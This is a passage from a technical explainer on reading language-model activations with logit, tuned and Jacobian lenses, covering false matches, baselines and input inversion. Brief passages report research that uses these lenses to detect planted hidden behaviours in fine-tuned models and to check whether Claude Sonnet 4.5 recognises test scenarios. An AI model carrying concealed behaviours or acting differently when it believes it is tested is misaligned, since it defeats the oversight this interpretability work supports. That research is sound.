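The first, a, is the average size of the effect on the final activations. The other two run from 0 to 1. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. A direction with a = 2, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.1 gets a strength of 0.18, while one with a = 1, ρ_τ = 0.9 and ρ_c = 0.9 gets 0.81. The lens therefore gives more weight to a topic that persists through a passage than to grammatical information that changes with every word, even if the model uses both.

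They tested this on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences in which they could set each factor separately. The lens's main directions generally appeared in the predicted order. They also propose variants that pick out fast-changing information, but have tested these only on the same toy task.

Averaging works less well for words with several meanings, so a word may be missing from an early readout because it is ambiguous. In Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues found that a country's name ranked first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards. Words from their antonym and translation prompts ranked only about 200th at layer 4, and those with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses in WordNet, a lexical database, while "decorative" has one. The researchers suggest that a word with many senses has no consistent effect until the context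 determines which sense applies, at around layer 16.

The average Jacobian may also not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues found clear differences in how strongly average and individual Jacobians stretch their inputs in four open models. A J-lens readout describes a typical effect, which may differ from the effect on the prompt being read.

### Why a derivative differs from a regression

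The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply the activation by a d × d matrix, but they return different words because they obtain the matrix differently. The tuned lens works like a regression, which finds the outputs that usually accompany an activation. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures how the output changes when the activation changes and everything else stays fixed.

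Suppose the final score for "red" is a + c, where a is one coordinate of the current activation and c is a contribution that attention will bring in later from another position. A second coordinate, b, marks the text as a question about colour but has no effect on the score. If c is about three times b in ordinary text, a regression on the current activation will predict the score as a + 3b. A lens fitted to outputs can therefore use b to predict information that attention hasn't brought in yet. The derivative of the score with respect to b is 0, since changing b alone doesn't change the score.

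Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show when the two approaches agree. Let f be the function that takes h to the average of the current and later final activations. If h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then:

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov stands for covariance, and the right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to f. On this account, the Jacobian lens is close to the best linear forecast of what the model will represent at its output. The researchers also derived the error that remains when f is curved or h isn't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, this error was larger in earlier layers, which they suggest is why readouts there are noisy.

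Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The regression slope and the derivative can then differ greatly. For example, a coordinate might always be either 0 or 10, and the output might rise from 0 to 10 as the coordinate goes from 4 to 6 and stay flat elsewhere. The derivative is 0 at every value that occurs, but the regression slope is 1. The theorem also treats the output as a function of h alone. In the "red" example, the output also depends on c, so the regression and the derivative would differ even if a, b and c were all Gaussian. The theorem is a useful link between the two methods, but it doesn't show that they are interchangeable in a language model.

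Yan and colleagues also examined which positions contribute to the average. They measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs, which they call short horizons, linked a position to itself or to its close neighbours. Others, which they call sparse concepts, involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or drew on many earlier ones. They then refitted the lens on Qwen3-8B using only some of the pairs. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, and "cell" in the table means one layer at one position.

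| Pairs of positions used | Cells with an intermediate concept in the top 10 | Final layers in a row with the correct next token first |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the largest 10% to 20% of pairs raised the count of cells by almost a fifth, but results were slightly worse on questions that need two or more facts. Because the measure counts cells rather than prompts, part of the increase may come from the same concepts appearing in more places. The researchers describe the work as still in progress.

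Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a different refinement, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to bring out known intermediate steps. Petrowitsch's team used it to read how fine-tuning had changed the weights of Qwen3.5-4B models with planted hidden behaviours. The J++-lens ranked words for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it rarely helped once the team combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

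### Comparing the lenses

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts: questions requiring several facts, word associations, multilingual prompts, order-of-operations arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was in neither the input nor the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and recorded whether the concept appeared in the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k.

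The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for questions requiring several facts and for associations, and large for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the association and poetry prompts, where the next token at the chosen position was just a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens vectors also had larger effects when the researchers removed or swapped them inside the model.

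The lenses ranked differently on next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The researchers regard the Jacobian lens's weak prediction as a strength, since they wanted a lens that shows the computation rather than its result. That is reasonable when the aim is to find intermediate steps, but the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for seeing when a model's next-word prediction settles.

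The table summarises what the lenses tended to show at each depth of Sonnet 4.5.

| Depth (%) | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Little that depends on the prompt |
| 38–58 | Intermediate steps begin to appear | Mostly noise | Likely output |
| 62–92 | Intermediate steps | Many of the same steps | Likely output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

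The comparison counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so concepts that the logit lens missed in earlier layers still counted if they appeared in later ones. Zahedi and colleagues measured this delay in Gemma 3 4B, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the state's name entered the Jacobian lens's top five at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. As a control, they looked for the name of a state from a different question, which never entered either lens's top five at that position. For the final answers to questions that the model was about to reason through in writing, the Jacobian lens was only one or two layers earlier than the logit lens.

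The large gap at "Dallas" makes sense because "Texas" is an unlikely next word there but may well be useful later in the sentence. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, which the logit lens leaves out. It is unclear how much of its advantage comes from this. Anthropic's researchers tried versions restricted to the current position or to later ones, and report fairly consistent results. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes from the same tests that versions restricted to one position outperform the logit lens only mildly, and that future tokens explain most of the gap. In the Qwen3-8B results above, the lens fitted only on same-position effects kept 91% of the full lens's count. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models and measures, since counting cells and scoring the best layer measure different things.

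Anthropic used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each by default for the Jacobian lens, but it already beat the other two lenses with 10 prompts, and adding more brought only modest gains.

### Two attempts at replication

Anthropic invited the review mentioned above and gave its author an advance draft, which the author's team used to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions. They report that the core claims held up. In their tests, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave access to intermediate variables, and the Jacobian lens did so better.

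The team also found that after ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the readout contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases, so a readout can return them whole. This finding wasn't in Anthropic's paper, and the review calls it preliminary.

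A self-described beginner got the opposite result with GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the token the model would choose next. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did better at 1 of 23 layers, where it ranked the token 220th and the logit lens ranked it 221st.

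In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the chosen token much higher than the Jacobian lens did. The logit lens gave it a median rank between 1 and 43, depending on the layer. With the Jacobian lens fitted on 150 sequences, the median ranks at the first nine layers were 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405, and the median reached single digits only at the last layer tested. The code seems sound, since setting J_l to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the derivatives matched a numerical check. Correcting for word frequency didn't change the outcome at any layer. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix entries let the Jacobian lens outperform the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but it did so by returning filler such as commas and spaces.

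Most of this result measures next-token recovery. The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at recovering the next token in Sonnet 4.5, so that part doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. The GPT-2 test had no prompts with a known intermediate concept, so it couldn't show whether the lens would have found one.

A second measurement is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens because it used the tokens one to five places ahead, which the lens should be better suited to. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically gave these tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller, but it grew from a factor of about 140 for the next token to about 1,400 for the token five places ahead. Even so, the words that follow in a text aren't necessarily the concepts the model is working with. The Jacobian lens also wasn't trained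 to produce accurate probabilities, so comparing probabilities is a harsh test of it.

A shortage of data is probably not the main explanation. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but moving to 150 changed little, and the successful Qwen replication used 25. The choice of positions to average over mattered far more. Skipping the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. GPT-2 has a few coordinates with extremely large values, which may have let early positions distort the average. The logit lens still did much better after this change.

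GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens needs the least correction. nostalgebraist developed the lens on GPT-2, and Belrose and colleagues say it works reasonably well there. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) finds that the logit lens is adequate on GPT-2 but agrees less with trained lenses in larger models. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, which leaves less room for coordinates to drift and for the model to work through intermediate steps. A fairer test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer correctly and that have a known intermediate step. It could also use one of the ready-made Jacobian lenses for GPT-2 that Zahedi and colleagues' viewer can load, which would help distinguish a poorly fitted lens from the limits of the model.

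## Why a nearest-word search returns false matches, and how they are filtered

Even a well-fitted lens returns ten words for a vector of random numbers, and a reader who knows the prompt can often find one that seems relevant. These false matches have several causes, so no single filter removes them all. Most filters also remove some correct words.

### The best match expected by chance

Suppose an activation and all V token vectors point in independent random directions in d dimensions. The cosine between any two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small, where d = 768. But a search returns the largest of V cosines, which is much larger than a typical one.

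In high dimensions these cosines closely follow a bell curve. The share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above the average is roughly e^(−z²/2), so about V · e^(−z²/2) tokens will score higher than z. The best match lies near the point where this number falls to one:

V · e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln V)

Multiplying z by the standard deviation gives the cosine of the best match:

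best cosine by chance ≈ √(2 ln V / d)

For GPT-2 small, with V = 50,257 and d = 768, this is about 0.17. For Llama 3 8B, with V = 128,256 and d = 4,096, it is about 0.08. Both are slightly high because e^(−z²/2) overstates the tail of the curve, and a more exact calculation gives 0.15 and 0.07. In GPT-2 small, a search of pure noise would therefore return a cosine of 0.15, even though that is four standard deviations above the average. The number of dimensions matters more than vocabulary size. Doubling V raises GPT-2 small's figure from 0.168 to 0.173, while doubling d lowers it to 0.119.

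If the count is set to ten instead of one, the same reasoning gives a cosine of 0.149 for the tenth-best token in a list of noise, so the scores hardly fall from the top of the list to the bottom. A list whose top score is well above the others is less likely to be noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a related measure, excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few scores lie far above the rest. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it stays near zero through the first third of the layers and then climbs. The researchers accept that this measure can't show whether the early activations contain nothing that words can describe or the lens fails to read what is there at that depth.

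### Why the baseline has to be measured

Real token vectors aren't independent. In the smallest GPT-Neo, nearly all input vectors share one direction, and Arora found an average cosine of 0.960 between them. Suppose, less extremely, that every token vector has a cosine of 0.5 with some shared direction, and that the activation does too. The cosine between the activation and any token vector then starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before any word-specific match is added, which is high enough that every token in the vocabulary would count as a real match by the formula's standard.

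False matches also fall on some tokens far more often than others. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) studies "hubs", entries that are among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of vectors. Hubs can arise because distances in high dimensions tend to be almost equal. Among 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25. A point slightly closer to the centre than the others then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points it has nothing else in common with. Using cosine similarity doesn't solve this, because it ranks neighbours exactly as distance does once all vectors have the same length. The researchers generally found hubs of this kind in five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters when they compared activations with one another, or token vectors with one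 another.

Several published corrections reduce the scores of hubs. One, cross-domain similarity local scaling, lowers a candidate's score more the closer the candidate is, on average, to its nearest neighbours. This also lowers the score of a word that really is relevant to many activations.

A more direct check is a null baseline, which applies the same readout where there is nothing to find. If "Texas" appears in the top ten at "Dallas", we can run the same layer of the lens on 1,000 unrelated prompts and count how often "Texas" appears in the top ten there. The match at "Dallas" is informative if the count is three, but close to worthless if it is 400, however high the cosine. Other baselines keep different parts of the readout fixed, so they expose different errors.

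| Null baseline | What stays the same | False matches it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Token table | Tokens that match almost any vector |
| Rotated token vectors | Lengths of the token vectors and angles between them | Matches that come from the shape of the table alone |
| Network with random weights | Architecture and method | Results that appear without any training |
| Shuffled positions | How often each token comes first | Tokens that come first throughout a text |
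| Unrelated prompts | Model, lens and token table | Tokens that the model's activations favour on any text |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using networks with random weights as controls. It reports training a simple classifier on a randomly initialised BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. The classifier predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy, although BERT had learned nothing. Randomising the whole network is too easy a test for a token readout, because it also randomises the token table, so the words are bound to be nonsense. A more demanding test keeps the trained table and randomises only some of the layers. The paper lists this kind of partial randomisation among its alternatives.

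To test whether the Jacobian lens picks up topics that persist through a text, Anthropic's researchers measured how often the same token ranked first at two nearby positions, and compared this with the rate after shuffling the positions. A comma that ranks first at every position can't create a gap between the two rates, because it still ranks first everywhere after shuffling. The real rate was near the shuffled one in the early layers, well above it in the middle layers, and fell back towards it in the last layers.

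A baseline rules out an explanation only if that explanation would also produce matches in the baseline. In another experiment by the same researchers, Claude models copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about something, such as citrus fruits. A trial counted as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and position. Without the instruction, the rate was about zero, which rules out coincidence. But mentioning the concept could raise the rate almost as much as telling the model to focus on it, so the comparison with no instruction can't separate deliberate focus from the effect of having just read the word.

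### Searching until something fits

A 200-token prompt run through a 32-layer model produces 6,400 lists, one per layer for each token, and their top ten entries total 64,000 words. Suppose a researcher suspects that the model has detected that it is being tested, and would accept any of 20 words as a sign of this. If the lists were random draws from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, about ten matches (64,000 × 20 / 128,256) would appear by chance.

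In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their word lists overlap heavily. This leaves fewer separate chances to find a match, but one false match can fill a whole column of the display and look like independent evidence from many layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that made the same mistake on purpose. The researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis marked spots in the salmon's brain as active, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the demonstration with the untrained BERT. It tested every combination of a layer and a main direction of variation for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment, and some combinations passed the usual 5% threshold.

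The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare language models on 13 languages, and required a probability below 0.05 / 39 = 0.0013. With 6,400 lists the threshold would be about 0.000008, and establishing a probability that small would take at least 128,000 null readings. Looking at fewer lists is usually more practical. A researcher who fixes the word, the layer and the position before looking has only one test to correct for.

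The rule for counting a match also needs to be specified, because it can change the result severalfold. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of unrelated words and counted a word as present if it entered the top 25. At each comma, about six of the words read so far were present when a match at any middle layer counted, but only one or two were present at any single layer. Both counts may be correct, since different layers can hold different words, but accepting a match at any layer also creates many more opportunities for chance matches.

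Choosing the words after seeing the lists has a similar effect. In a study of whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test scenario, the same researchers chose 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "mock", from those that had entered the top 20 at some layer and position in six prompts. This is a sensible way to choose targets for an intervention, but finding these tokens in the same six prompts would not be evidence, because the selection guaranteed it.

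A researcher who decides everything beforehand can't discover anything unexpected. A compromise is to explore freely on one set of prompts, write down the words, layers and positions that look interesting, and test only those on a new set.

### Frequent words and long vectors

Some tokens get a fixed bonus in every readout, regardless of the prompt or the lens. GPT-2's final LayerNorm ends by adding a fixed vector b to the activation, which raises or lowers each token's score by the dot product of b with that token's vector in W_U. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that this bonus closely follows how common a word is. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.78.

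This bonus affected the results of the GPT-2 replication that favoured the logit lens over the Jacobian lens. The replication's author measured a correlation of 0.656 between the bonus and the logarithm of token frequency, over a sample of 300,000 tokens, and then subtracted the bonus from both lenses. At the first layer, the median rank of the token that the model would choose worsened from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the token higher, but much of its apparent success at this layer had come from the bonus, which is the same for every activation. Common words are often the right answer, so a list headed by common words scores well without using the activation. The Jacobian lens's new rank is worse than the 25,129 that a random ordering would give, which suggests that the rest of its score favoured rare words.

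Subtracting the bonus makes the readout a worse guide to the coming output, because the model uses the bonus to produce that output. Kobayashi and colleagues found that removing b from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest version and from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest. The larger models depend much less on b, so subtracting it should also matter less for them. The RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen models usually has no b to subtract.

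Frequency can affect the readout in other ways, however. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In Pythia 410M, the model's output moved closer to plain token frequencies as the model became less certain. A readout of "the", "and" and a comma may therefore be accurate when the model has no strong prediction.

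Nielsen and colleagues also recommend keeping frequent words when reading predictions. They collected the ten most probable next tokens for 50,000 short contexts, and in every model they tested, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000 of these lists. The most common of these hubs were a line break, "and", "the", a comma and "in". On one set of texts, Pythia's first choice was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. These results come from the model's actual output, but a middle layer that lists the same words may not have computed any prediction yet.

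In *Patterns and Messages*, Chris McCormick tried a blunter filter on GPT-2 small. McCormick searched the vocabulary for the words nearest to various internal vectors as the model read "The baseball player hit a home run". The closest matches were often very common words or very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When a list's combined bias was too large, the program replaced the whole list with the label "high bias". This removed clutter, but McCormick suspects it also hid real matches, since some vectors in the first layer closely resembled the input word and the input included "The" and "a". The same filter would hide many real matches in a search for the words of a prompt, because so many of them are common.

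Longer vectors give some tokens a different kind of advantage. If the activation points in a random direction, a token's dot product with it averages zero, but the spread is proportional to the length of the token's vector. Longer vectors therefore produce more extreme scores in both directions, and a top-ten list includes only the high ones. GPT-2's best chance match is about 4.25 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal distribution, a vector 20% longer than the others is roughly 19 times as likely to reach that score. Dividing by vector length removes this advantage, but the scores then no longer match the model's own.

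### A few very large coordinates

In some models, a few activation coordinates are much larger than all the others. If an activation has 768 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1 or −1, the large one accounts for 10,000 / 10,767, or 93%, of the squared length. The activation's cosine with any token then depends mainly on the token's value in that coordinate. If the coordinate is large on every prompt, the search returns the same few tokens each time.

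This explains why keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's matrix entries seemed to help in the GPT-2 replication. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 test prompts, and the remaining entries traced back to two of the three coordinates that earlier research had identified as unusually large in GPT-2. Keeping the largest entries had selected these outliers and discarded almost everything that varied between prompts.

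An easy way to detect this problem is to count how many different tokens come first across a set of varied prompts, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. To correct it, we can subtract each coordinate's average over many prompts and divide by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because of its size. But this also magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain little except noise.

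### The text used to fit the lens

A fitted lens can also favour certain words because of the text it was fitted on. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top word was "London" with the English-fitted lens and 伦敦 ("London") with the Chinese-fitted one.

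They repeated the comparison on 80 prompts (90 for German) at four layers of each model. As a baseline, they also compared lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. The table gives the range over the four layers. Its last column refers to shared "features", which are part of their remedy.

| Lenses compared | Different top token (%) | Same dominant feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 51–80 | 26–75 |
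| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 29–80 | 36–81 |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 64–100 | 44–78 |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and English | 1–8 | 96–99 |
| Ministral-3-8B, Chinese and Chinese | 2–10 | 84–99 |

Lenses fitted on the same language rarely disagreed, so the choice of individual texts explains little of the difference. Fitting the Qwen lenses on three times as many texts didn't make the English and Chinese ones agree. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, most of the top tokens across layers were in Latin script with the English-fitted lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese-fitted one.

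Anthropic's researchers found English words in the middle layers while the model read a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. They may be right, but He and colleagues' results mean the language of the words isn't enough to show it. A reviewer whom Anthropic had invited to comment raised a separate worry about vector length. The vectors for a word and its translation probably point in similar directions, and if the English one is longer, it will tend to rank higher even when the activation favours neither language. The reviewer still thought the evidence as a whole pointed towards English.

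The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so it avoids the first problem but not the second. Trinley and colleagues used it to compare three models on translation tasks. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B showed mostly English words until the final layers, and a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese showed mostly Chinese ones. Aya-23-8B, whose training text was more balanced, showed several languages, including Japanese, although English still led. The lens therefore doesn't produce mostly English words from every model. But a model trained mainly on one language might also have longer vectors for that language, so these results don't rule out an effect of vector length.

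He and colleagues' remedy is to compare the lenses by what their top tokens have in common. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few shared directions, on the token vectors in W_U. This splits each token's vector w into parts:

w = μ + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + r

Here μ is the average token vector, each d is a shared direction, or feature, each z is the amount of that feature in this token, and r is the remainder. In the main version, at most 256 z values are above zero. Taking the dot product of each part with the activation that reaches W_U splits the token's score into matching parts. For example, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributed −0.06. The largest features concerned software defects.

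"London" and 伦敦 have separate vectors in W_U, but the same feature contributed most to both scores. An early summary of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported such agreement on 77 of 80 prompts. The revised paper counts layer by layer and gives the lower figures in the table. In the cases where the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses had different top tokens, the dominant feature matched 44% of the time on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral. Comparing features therefore recovers some of the agreement that comparing tokens misses, but far from all of it.

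The method takes 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor for each model, and a second training run can divide the same score differently. The dominant feature may also account for only a small part of the score, since it typically took 65 to 107 features to account for 80% of the contributions. A text collection still has some influence on the method, although the early summary suggested otherwise. Training includes a term that preserves the scores of top tokens on English text, and the activation still passes through the fitted lens before the features are applied. A simpler check is to fit lenses in two or three languages and keep only the concepts that appear in all of them, whatever language the words are in. For a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B, this takes about 22 to 33 processor-hours, or about 11 per lens.

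### Thresholds, synonyms and averages

A top-ten list always has ten entries, but a list limited by a minimum score can be empty. Trinley and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. At most ten tokens can reach that threshold at once, and it is about 5,000 times the probability each token in GPT-2's vocabulary would have if all were equally likely.

A threshold of 0.1 can miss a concept whose probability is spread over many tokens. If the model splits its probability between "fake", "Fake", "false", "mock" and several others, each may fall below 0.1 even though together they hold most of the probability. Trinley and colleagues therefore also added up the probabilities of synonyms within each language. This makes the measure fairer to concepts with many names, but a longer list of synonyms also gives a concept more chances to match by accident. The lists should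 be about equally long, and the researcher should finalize them before looking at any results.

A fixed threshold may also be stricter at some layers than at others. Trinley and colleagues' formula multiplies the activation by W_U without normalising it first, so tripling the activation's length without changing its direction triples every score. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If they score 6 and 3, it gives 0.95 and 0.05. Normalising removes this effect, but it doesn't make the probabilities comparable between layers. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that mainly adjust the model's confidence, with little effect on which token ranks first, and a logit lens applied to earlier layers skips them. Setting each layer's threshold from a null baseline is safer, for instance at the score that only 1% of unrelated prompts exceed.

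Subtracting the mean removes whatever many activations have in common, such as a shared direction or a constant outlier, without anyone having to identify it. To obtain a vector for a concept, Anthropic's researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0), the average is (10, 0, 0) and the concept's token vector is (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the activation and the token vector is 0.10 before the subtraction and 1 after it.

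Subtracting the baseline average leaves only how this prompt's activation differs from that average, so the choice of baseline prompts affects which words the search returns. If all 100 baseline prompts are requests for information, "question" and "answer" will disappear from the readout even if the model represents them strongly. If the activation is close to the average, the remainder is mostly noise, but the search still returns ten words.

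### Splitting an activation into several words

A top-ten list scores every token separately, so near-synonyms can fill it by all matching the same part of the activation. Sparse decomposition looks instead for a small set of token vectors that add up to the activation:

h ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least 0

Anthropic's researchers use J-lens vectors for v and find the set by gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. It picks the vector with the largest dot product with h, subtracts the best-fitting multiple of it from h, and picks the next vector by its dot product with the remainder. After each pick, it also adjusts the multiples of the earlier vectors in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This takes less computation than recalculating the best multiples from scratch.

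For example, take h = (5, 0, 3) and three token vectors of length 1.

| Token | Vector | Dot product with h | Dot product after removing "ocean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ocean" | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| "sea" | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 4.8 | 0 |
| "night" | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

A top-two list gives "ocean" and "sea". Gradient pursuit also picks "ocean" first, with an amount of 5, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 3). "Sea" doesn't match this remainder, so the second pick is "night", with an amount of 3. Together, the two picks rebuild h exactly.

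The number of words k needs its own baseline because adding even meaningless vectors improves the fit. By chance, the best of 128,256 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.07 with the activation, and so accounts for 0.07², or 0.5%, of its squared length. Twenty-five such picks would account for about 12%. Anthropic's researchers compared J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions and stopped at the k where another J-lens vector improved the fit less than another random one. This k was near zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and typically about 25 in the middle ones. At that k, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activation's variance than the random directions did, so most of the activation was not explained by words.

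Sparse decomposition removes repetition, but it can also remove correct words. If h were (5, 1.5, 3), "sea" would score 5.22 and "ocean" 5, so a small change in the activation would swap them. The absence of one synonym is therefore not evidence about what the model represents. A false match chosen early also affects later picks, because it removes part of the activation that a correct word would have explained. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, many different sets of words can rebuild the same activation about equally well.

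## Recovering the input sentence by proposing words and checking each one

Null baselines and thresholds make false matches rarer, but they can't confirm that a particular word is right. We can, however, do an exact check on claims about the text the model was given. If we know the first four words of a prompt and suspect that the fifth is "river", we can run the model on those four words plus "river" and see whether the fifth activation is the same.

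This works because nothing later in the prompt can affect the fifth activation. The check also avoids mismatched coordinates because it compares an activation from layer 10 with another activation from layer 10, not with a row of W_E or a vector in W_U.

### One word at a time

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIPIT, a procedure based on this check. It takes the activations at every position of one layer and recovers the tokens from left to right. The paper's example uses a vocabulary of three words, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". The table adds invented activations of two numbers each. Suppose the observed activations are (2, 1) at position 1 and (0, 3) at position 2.

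| Candidate | Position 1 | Position 2, after "a" | Position 2, after "c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| "b" | (1, 4) | (0, 3) | (2, 2) |
| "c" | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 5) |

SIPIT first runs the model on each word alone. Only "a" gives (2, 1), so "a" must be the first word. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" gives (0, 3). The last column shows that if SIPIT had wrongly chosen "c" as the first word, none of the three candidates would give (0, 3).

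The search identifies each token before moving to the next, so the maximum number of model runs grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 takes at most 20 × 50,257 runs, or about a million, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

Computers round their numbers, so a real check has to accept activations that are very close but not identical. In the example, the two closest candidate activations after "a" are (0, 3) and (0, 2), which are 1 apart. Any tolerance below half that gap accepts at most one word. If rounding had changed the observed activation to (0, 2.7), a tolerance of 0.4 would accept "b", which is 0.3 away, and reject "c", which is 0.7 away. Finding the smallest gap in a real model would mean running every candidate, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token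 passes, or setting it from activations for known text.

### Whether two prompts can share an activation

The check can identify the prompt only if different prompts rarely produce the same activation. Some parts of the model do discard information. Normalisation, for example, turns h and 3h into the same vector. But a vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only a finite number of prompts, and their activations are scattered points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Normalisation would merge two of them only if they pointed in exactly the same direction.

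Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same activations. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to activations is injective. This holds even for the activation at the last position alone.

The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last activation. The researchers then show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten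 it into a set with no volume, so training doesn't create such collisions either.

The theorem has several conditions:

- Attention must run only from later positions to earlier ones, as in GPT-2 but not BERT.
- The feed-forward networks must use smooth functions. The 18 modern models that the researchers surveyed all do.
- The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

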